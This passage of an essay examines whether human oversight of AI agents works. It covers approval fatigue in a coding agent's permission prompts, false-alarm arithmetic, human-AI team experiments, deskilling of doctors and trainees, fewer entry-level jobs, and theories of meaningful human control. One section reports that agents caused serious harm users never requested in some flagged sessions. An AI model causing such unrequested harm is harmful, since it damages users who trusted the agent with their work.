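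Telling people to be more sceptical won't fully solve the problem, because they also reject good advice. In another radiology experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, AI predictions did not improve average performance. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. If a radiologist and an AI system both rely on the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings.

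### Approving by habit

People who approve an agent's actions may not evaluate them at all. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve those too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to object when a decision is larger and comes up less often.

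An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence of habit. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands, with the results below.

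| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automated check stopped 89.0% of the commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised this to only 89.6%. The testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed than the ones it stopped. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6.

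These numbers come from a company promoting its own automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People may be more careful when a command could delete their own files. However, 62% of real users have at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue". In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once without approving each step, but still reviewing the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

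Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default on several plans, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Poor human approval can thus lead a company to remove the human step rather than hire more careful approvers.

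### Mostly false alarms

Even an attentive reviewer can produce flags that are nearly all wrong. Suppose an agent produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer reads them all, catches 70% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The result is 70 correct flags and 1,998 false alarms, so only about 3% of the flags are right. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the share of flags that are right is

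H·p/(H·p + F·(1 − p)).

If 2% of the outputs were wrong instead of 0.1%, about 42% of the same reviewer's flags would be right. A flag from an equally skilled reviewer is less likely to be right when the agent makes fewer errors.

Finding errors this way is also expensive. Reading the outputs at five minutes each takes 8,333 hours. If investigating a flag takes 20 minutes, the 2,068 flags take another 689 hours. Each of the 70 errors takes about 129 hours to find, which costs roughly $5,200 at $40 an hour. Spending that much is worthwhile for some errors in medicine or engineering, but not for a wrong payment that costs $300 to fix.

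Investigators may also come to ignore the flags. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes network security analysts who work long, monotonous shifts sifting through large numbers of alerts, most of them false. Someone who has just dismissed 30 false alarms may dismiss the next one without much thought, so approval by habit can recur at this later stage.

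### When overruling the machine helps

The false alarms do more damage if nobody investigates them and the reviewer's opinion is final. If each output is a yes-or-no decision and the reviewer reverses every one that looks wrong, the reviewer corrects 70 errors but creates 1,998 new ones. The total rises from 100 to 2,028, and accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 98%.

With two options, reversing a wrong decision makes it right and reversing a right one makes it wrong. Let a be the machine's accuracy, v the fraction of its decisions that the person overrides and q the fraction of those in which the machine was wrong. The final accuracy is

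a + v(2q − 1).

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding the machine helps only when the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrides. Someone who is less accurate than the machine overall can still meet this condition by overriding it rarely and choosing those cases well.

When the two mistakes differ in cost, the threshold moves, as it did for the possibly fraudulent invoice. If letting an error through costs L and stopping a good output costs B, intervening pays when

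q > B/(L + B).

If a reviewer's flags are right about 3% of the time, acting on all of them is worthwhile only when letting an error through does at least 29 times as much harm as blocking something correct. Holding a good invoice for a day might cost $5 and paying a bad one $300, which is 60 times as much, so it would make sense to hold every flagged invoice. It would not make sense to reverse a medical diagnosis on such weak evidence.

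The condition is stricter when there are more than two options, because a person may replace one wrong answer with another. If the replacement is right 60% of the time when the machine was wrong, overriding improves accuracy only if the machine was wrong in more than 62.5% of the overridden cases.

### Experiments with human–AI teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, the combination scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

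When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, beating the people by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 relative to the AI alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

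In one experiment, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help. In a second experiment with the same design, the task was to classify birds. The AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help.

The override formula shows how people might have lost those four points on the hotel reviews. If they overrode the AI on 20% of the reviews, for example, the AI must have been wrong on 40% of those. That is more than its overall error rate of 27%, so they would have been picking out reviews where the AI was more likely to be wrong, but not accurately enough to help.

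On average, giving people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. But in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice.

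When people got both explanations and the correct answers, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.30. With explanations alone, they fell short by 0.31, and only this second figure was clearly different from zero. No experiment varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Still, people can hardly learn when to distrust a machine if they never find out when it was wrong. This is a particular problem in work such as long-term lending, where mistakes take years to show.

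Most of the AI systems in these experiments were simple classifiers, and even the early work with chatbots is now dated. In a 2024 trial that Margondai and colleagues describe, doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviewed earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. People with AI help were not more accurate than the AI alone in any of them.

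When the AI is more accurate than the person using it, that person could improve their results by always following it. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) observe in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that this raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

### Diagnosis with newer models

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model on material that included real emergency cases. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care.

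The gap was larger in simulated cases in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it selects questions for the patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, while general physicians were right 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

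Park (2026) notes on the Korean site iNews24 that the comparison didn't include the specialists or teams who would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's. However, the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Both studies compared doctors with AI and didn't test doctors as overseers, but the scores suggest how hard overseeing would be. If the general physicians and MAI-DxO make unrelated errors on the journal's cases, only the system would be right in 53% of cases (0.83 × 0.64) and only the physician in 6% (0.17 × 0.36). When only one of them is right, it would be the physician about one time in ten.

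A physician who could always recognise those cases would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. One who insisted on their own diagnosis at every disagreement would lower it to 36%. The possible gain is probably smaller than six points, because some cases are hard for everyone.

### Where a weaker checker helps

People can still improve accuracy if their errors differ from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made systematically different errors. Berger and colleagues likewise say that the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgments are well documented. Combining judgments this way is different from showing a person the AI's answer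 and asking whether it looks right.

For a decision with two equally likely options, if the judges' errors are unrelated, the best way to combine their votes is to give each one a weight of

log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is now the chance that the judge is right. A machine that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a person who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One such person should not overrule the machine, and neither should two, but three who all disagree with it should. If the machine is right 98% of the time, it takes five.

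In principle this could employ many people, since each has to reach an answer without seeing the machine's. But they would be redoing the whole job, and a firm that bought an agent to save labour would have little reason to pay for that.

Oversight takes much less labour when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A clerk can confirm that an invoice matches an order without knowing how the agent found the order. Bainbridge's impossible task arises when checking requires the same ability as deciding, as it often does in diagnosis. Bainbridge suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Oversight would then slow a firm's machines as well as add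 to its wage bill.

AI can also help people judge work they could not do themselves. Margondai and colleagues cite experiments in which two capable models argued for opposite answers before a weaker judge who lacked some of their information. The debate raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, but the gains shrank or disappeared in other settings.

### Choosing the cases and planting errors

Reviewers also do better when the outputs they see are more likely to contain errors. In the example of 100,000 outputs, suppose an automated filter selects 1,000 for review, including 80 of the 100 errors. A reviewer with the same skill catches 56 errors and raises about 18 false alarms, so three quarters of the flags are correct. Reading takes 83 hours instead of 8,333. The catch rate might also rise because errors are more common in this set. At 85%, the reviewer would find 68 errors, nearly as many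 as by reading all 100,000 outputs.

Nobody sees the 20 errors that the filter misses, and these may be errors that AI systems tend to share. For most firms, the saving would still be worth the risk. But the filter, which is one of the best ways to make human review effective, also removes 99% of the reading and with it most of the reviewers' jobs.

A firm can't tell how well its reviewers are doing without knowing how many errors they missed. It can find out by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Margondai and colleagues recommend this as a direct test for rubber-stamping. By the sampling formula used for audits, about 81 seeded errors are enough to measure a catch rate near 70% to within ten percentage points. If the seeded errors include payments, the firm has to make sure they never reach the bank.

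It's less certain that planted errors make people more vigilant. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that improved detection was a burst of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback. The burst also increased false alarms, which matters when good outputs far outnumber bad ones. If the reviewer of 100,000 outputs wrongly flagged 3% of the good ones instead of 2%, that would add 999 false alarms.

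*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) returns to planted targets as a remedy and notes that the effect has been hard to reduce. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not raise detection above that of double screening. Double screening needs more labour, so it would also create more jobs. Motivation may also matter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that both influences helped, though an employer who gave staff false feedback would risk losing their trust.

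Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. A firm that plants errors to test its reviewers might avoid this problem by telling them afterwards which errors it planted. This would also give reviewers the quick feedback that lenders lack.

Breaks are a simpler remedy for fading attention. *The vigilance decrement* describes an early experiment in which people's responses slowed during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved when the watch was interrupted after 40 minutes. If a firm followed Bainbridge's half-hour limit and gave monitors another half hour away from the screen, it would need twice as many people to keep every screen covered. It could avoid most of the extra hiring by giving monitors other work between watches, or by using an alarm in place of human monitors.

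## Where skilled overseers would come from

Breaks and planted errors only help reviewers who can recognise a bad output. Most people who can do that today learned by doing the work themselves, and AI agents are now taking over that work.

Suppose an agent takes over invoice matching in an accounts office. A clerk who did the matching for ten years stops practising and eventually no longer notices an odd order number. A trainee who joins after the change never learns to notice one. A colleague who reviews the agent's hardest cases stays as sharp as ever, but the agent learns from each correction until the firm no longer needs a reviewer, and then nobody will pay for the colleague's skill.

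Deskilling can mean either losing a skill or failing to acquire it, though *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey about lung medicine, uses the word only for skills that doctors already had. The two problems have different remedies, neither of which would help the reviewer. Regular practice may restore a lost skill, while a trainee needs a first job or some substitute for one.

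### A shrinking stock of experience

Catalini and colleagues call the failure to train new experts the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, reviewers' experience, S_nm, makes checking cheaper, and it changes at a rate of

dS_nm/dt = δ·T_e^γ·(T_m + σ·T_sim)^(1−γ) − d·S_nm.

T_e is time spent in education, T_m in routine work and T_sim in simulated practice. The parameter σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the simulation resembles the real work. A higher γ means theory matters more and practice less, and δ is the speed of learning. The last term is the experience lost each year, at a rate d. For a whole profession, that would include losses from retirement as well as forgetting.

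Because the equation multiplies education by practice, neither can fully replace the other. If practice falls to zero, no amount of education adds any experience. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to push T_m towards zero because agents are cheaper, and the training disappears as a side effect.

In the illustrative table below, a profession starts with experience of 100. It loses a tenth of its experience each year and, before agents arrive, gains 10, so the total is stable. Theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5). Agents then take over three quarters of the routine work, which halves the yearly gain, since the square root of the remaining 0.25 is 0.5. The amount of checking firms want grows by 5% a year. The last two columns show what happens if people spend the freed time in simulations that are half as useful as real work.

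| Years | Checking wanted | Experience, no simulation | Hours needed (start = 1) | Experience, with simulation | Hours needed (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 128 | 80 | 1.6 | 91 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 163 | 67 | 2.4 | 86 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 265 | 56 | 4.7 | 82 | 3.3 |

After ten years without simulated practice, the profession needs 2.4 times as many hours to do 1.6 times as much checking. Most of the increase in hours comes from demand, which might grow more slowly if machines do more of the checking.

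The equation also leaves out anything people learn from checking an agent's work. A junior who reviews fifty of an agent's credit decisions and later finds out which were wrong has presumably learned something about credit. If so, experience would fall more slowly than in the table. But someone who approves requests by habit, or who never hears how they turned out, won't learn much.

A shortage would also arrive later than the equation implies. If it takes eight years to train a senior auditor, a firm that stops hiring trainees now will have its usual number of senior auditors for most of that time. When it notices the gap, it will need another eight years to fill it.

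A smaller supply isn't necessarily a shortage, however. If a department once needed 50 experienced clerks and now needs ten to oversee its agents, and a tenth of them leave each year, it has to train one person a year instead of five. A shortage develops if every firm tries to hire that person from elsewhere instead of training one.

### Doctors and pilots out of practice

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who began using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. According to Scientific American, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after.

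The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the rate was 25.3% with the AI system switched on. Oddly, that is lower than the same doctors' rate before they had any help. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or something else about the work had changed.

Critics have suggested several such changes. The clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been overworked. Margondai and colleagues list other published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Two other measures, adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, showed no significant decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) classes the result as a signal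 that needs further testing.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six did better afterwards than before, and three did worse. Given the margin of error, their true rate afterwards could have been anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so a moderate loss is still possible.

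Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies might be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when researchers measured their unaided performance, while Budzyń's doctors were still using it for other patients. Any loss may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital whose AI system breaks down for a month, but it's less reassuring about oversight, because an overseer has to be able to disagree with AI while working with it every day. Budzyń's study measured something closer to that situation. However, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues also discuss, found that detection without AI held steady after doctors started using it. Some of those doctors may have been improving anyway, which could hide a loss.

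Research on pilots gives a better idea of which skills are at risk. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely did so, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

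If the same is true of office work, a reviewer who hasn't filled in a payment form for years might still do it perfectly, but be slower at the skill oversight needs, which is noticing that something about the payment is wrong.

### Learning with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. Half could use an AI assistant. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. On a quiz about the library afterwards, they scored 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

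Participants who handed the whole task to the assistant generally learned little, while those who asked it to explain ideas learned much more. They chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so it can't show whether someone who works with AI for three years ends up a worse programmer. But the results do cast doubt on the idea that trainees will pick up the necessary knowledge while an assistant does the work.

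In an earlier experiment, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of AI help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better than the control group on practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

The Norwegian trial is more encouraging about trainees. Its seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped using it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI were about the same. Using AI seems not to have taught these doctors anything lasting or done them any obvious harm, although three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors still steered the camera and examined the bowel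 themselves, so they got much more practice than a trainee gets when an agent does the entire job.

People once worried that calculators would erode students' skills, and this is now the standard example of a false alarm. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem solving. The older review, by Hembree and Dessart (1986), found an exception in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. Schools continued to teach arithmetic by hand, so the studies support combining machines with deliberate practice but provide less evidence about the effects of removing that practice.

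Margondai and colleagues also point to 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Technology may keep people sharp, but people who are already sharp are also more likely to use it. A study of satellite navigation, however, found that habitual users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. Generative AI could be worse than tools that supply only a sum or a route because it composes the whole answer, but this is still a hypothesis.

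### Fewer first jobs

According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, entry-level jobs have traditionally both got work done and provided training. A firm that automates the work and stops hiring for those jobs may not notice that it has also ended the training.

A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. It attributes the gap to people whom firms never hired rather than to layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its average since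 2021, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

That decline is fairly small. If entry-level jobs had averaged 20% of advertisements, they would now make up between 18.4% and 19.4%. The report also acknowledges that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the 1.5 million.

The timing partly supports these other explanations. Entry-level advertisements in New York fell by roughly 37% between 2022 and 2024, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026). ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, and agents that can do a junior's work came later. Some firms may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, but interest rates had already started to rise. CareerForce, a Minnesota state website, reports that the largest technology firms' hiring of new graduates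 has fallen by more than half since 2019.

Comparing graduates in different subjects partly gets around this problem, since they all face the same interest rates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. But many of these subjects lead to jobs in technology, which hired heavily during the pandemic and is sensitive to interest rates.

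Employers report nearly the opposite. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers this spring. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% had reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Because the survey counts employers rather than jobs, these figures could still accompany a fall in total hiring. For example, if 46 firms each hired two more graduates and 13 firms each hired 20 fewer, total hiring would fall by 168. Growing firms may also be more likely to try AI.

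In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that AI had no detectable effect on employment across 321 occupations up to 2025, although real wage growth was weaker in the occupations that used AI most. A shift from junior to senior staff within an occupation might not show up in its employment totals, at least for a while.

AI has probably reduced hiring of juniors in some occupations, though nobody has yet measured the effect well. The cause matters to the future supply of overseers mainly because it affects how long the reduction will last. A graduate who can't find a job because of high interest rates misses the same training as one whose job went to an AI agent, but firms will hire more graduates when interest rates fall.

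### Writing down what experts know

The reviewer in the accounts office faces what Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". They model the growth of the knowledge available to machines as

dK_total/dt = δ·(A + K_IP)·(T_nm + T_m)_R&D + β·T_nm,

where A is public knowledge, K_IP is knowledge that firms keep to themselves, and K_total is the sum of the two. The first term is deliberate research, which needs people's time for both unmeasured work, T_nm, and measurable work, T_m. The second is a by-product of checking: for every hour of it, software records something, at a rate β, that can help train the next system. More knowledge makes automation cheaper, so overseers gradually help to automate their own jobs.

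In the model, experts who record their experience know as much as before, but their knowledge is worth less because the firm can now copy part of it.

The second term is crude, though. It assumes that the machine learns as much from an hour of a novice's checking as from an hour of an expert's. It also has no diminishing returns, so a clerk's thousandth correction of the same mistake adds as much as the first, which is hard to believe. Reviewers whose cases keep changing, because fraudsters invent new tricks or the law changes, should stay useful for longer than the equation implies.

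Experts might do better if they all refused to record what they know, but each has a financial reason to agree. Suppose a company offers 1,000 specialists $30,000 each to write down how they work, and each contribution lowers every specialist's future earnings by $200. Whatever the others do, a specialist ends up $29,800 better off by accepting than by refusing. But if they all accept, each loses $200,000 in future earnings and is $170,000 worse off than if they had all refused. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. A professional body could in principle organise a refusal, but it would have to include specialists in other countries too.

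Many people have accepted paid work training AI. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) covers Americans who teach AI what they learned over a career, and reports that companies have cited AI as the top reason for layoffs so far in 2026.

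*Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng, explains why AI companies want this work. A computer can automatically test whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. So the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, they are paying to make unmeasured work measurable.

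The article follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost her work in content marketing to ChatGPT. An AI interviewer asked about her CV, and Mercor required her to install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing ideal answers and listing what made them ideal. She enjoyed the work and the pay was good. Two days later the project stopped, and a manager soon announced that it was cancelled. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted the job, which was grading real conversations with a chatbot, and worked until she had to sleep.

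Grading conversations is close to auditing, although these grades are probably used to train a later system. This work shows that displaced professionals can be paid for their judgment. But 30,000 people is tiny compared with the 1.5 million missing jobs, and a project can end as soon as the client has enough criteria. The work also relies on experience gained in earlier jobs without replacing it. Katya, for example, could judge marketing copy because she had once been paid to write it.

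### Practice, and who would pay for it

Firms could deliberately maintain people's skills, as airlines do. US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. They also require simulator training that includes flying departures and arrivals by hand and recovering from a stall. In the simulator, pilots can rehearse emergencies that most of them will never face in the air.

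An accounts office could have its reviewers process the invoices themselves every tenth day, without the agent. It would then need about 11% more reviewers (1/0.9) to do the same amount of checking, so keeping people competent would create some jobs.

Working without the machine may not be enough to preserve skills, however. Budzyń's doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and if their skills really declined, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. Casner's results suggest practising the thinking more than the routine. For example, reviewers might decide a case before seeing the agent's answer, or look for the cause of a fault their manager has planted.

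Simulated practice can also provide quick feedback where real work can't. A trainee lender could judge 200 ten-year-old loan applications in a week and find out immediately which borrowers had repaid. On the job, that would take a decade. Catalini and colleagues are hopeful that AI could generate practice tailored to each person and help people discover early what they are good at. But old cases include only old kinds of mistake, and if an AI system invents new cases, it may leave out the mistakes that AI systems tend not to notice.

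The larger problem is who would pay for the training. Suppose it costs $100,000 to turn a graduate into a competent reviewer, who then prevents $50,000 more in losses each year than an untrained one would. Other firms would pay this reviewer an extra $30,000 a year, so the firm that did the training has to match that and keeps only $20,000 of the annual benefit. If reviewers stay for four years on average, the firm gets back $80,000 and loses $20,000 on the training. The training would prevent $500,000 in losses over a ten-year career, but most of the benefit would go to the reviewer and later employers.

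The economist Gary Becker analysed this problem in *Human Capital* (1964). Firms will pay to teach skills that are useful only to them, such as knowing their own software, but are reluctant to pay for skills that workers could take to a competitor. Workers therefore pay for general skills themselves, often by accepting low wages while they learn. That arrangement worked as long as trainees did useful work in the meantime. If an AI agent does that work for less, the firm has no reason to employ trainees even at a low wage, and they must pay to practise.

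On these numbers the training would be worth paying for, since $30,000 a year for ten years is three times what it costs. But many graduates couldn't borrow $100,000, and any who did would be taking a considerable risk. If machines could do the checking after three years, a graduate would have earned back only $90,000.

A firm could ask trainees to repay the cost of their training if they leave early, which would protect its investment but make it hard for them to escape a bad employer. Regulators could require regular practice for everyone who does a certain kind of oversight, as they do for pilots. Competitors then couldn't save money by skipping it, but they could still hire people trained elsewhere. A levy on all firms in an industry would make those that hire trained reviewers share the cost of training them. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to invest in simulated practice.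 Whoever pays would have to guess how many overseers the economy will need in ten years and how soon machines will be able to do their work.

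## What separates real control from a signature

Control is meaningful if a person has the knowledge, time and authority to change a wrong outcome, and does so. An accountant who has eight seconds for each invoice, or who cannot hold a payment, will stop few bad invoices, however well trained. A nominal sign-off is an approval that the person would have given whether or not the output was right. Meaningful control and nominal sign-off can look identical in a firm's records, since both leave a name, a date and the word "approved".

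### Reasons and responsibility

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners adopted it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person can be present, and even able to affect part of what a system does, without controlling it. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps cause the result, but has neither the information nor the options that control requires.

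Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person who designs, deploys or uses it understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

A system can fail the tracking condition while producing good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs, but did it by looking for snow in the background. An invoice agent might similarly catch every forged invoice in a trial because all the forgeries came from new email addresses. The finance manager wants to stop fraud, but the agent responds to the age of the address, so it would miss a forgery sent from a real supplier's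 hacked account.

The tracing condition fails when understanding and responsibility belong to different people. Suppose the agent's developers know it can't recognise forgeries but assume the finance department checks for them. The finance manager accepts responsibility for the payments but believes the agent detects forgeries. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see the same danger when programmers know a weapon's limits but commanders overestimate what it can do.

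This account doesn't require many overseers, because the reasons that a system tracks can be those of its designers or of lawmakers, and nobody has to approve each action. Changing the surroundings can also help. If automated cars can't deal safely with cyclists, for example, a city could give the cars their own lanes. But control doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon.

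### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the individual overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that four things are necessary and together sufficient for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores objections by default both give the overseer only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had plenty of causal power but lacked this knowledge. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts that the plant's instruments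 showed a valve as closed when it was open, and that no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators then took steps that uncovered the core.

Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out. An overseer who is exhausted, or whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, may lack it. An overseer who doesn't want to reduce the risk lacks fitting intentions. For example, a racist who oversees a university's admissions software could override it to harm the applicants that oversight should protect. A hiring manager faces a less extreme conflict when they have to guard against unfairness while also inviting only the candidates who look strongest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adds that a satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely but can't ensure them.

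Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so they see an effective overseer as a morally responsible one with the right intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough.

In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) describes signs that human involvement is only formal. He calls a system "quasi-automated" if the only human part is a person rubber-stamping the results. This is more likely when the person has little time or support, is poorly qualified, has incomplete information, or has to adapt to the machine rather than the reverse. Heavy legal liability is another sign, because the employer may want the person there mainly to take the blame. So is a lack of authority to change decisions, or a failure to use that authority regularly.

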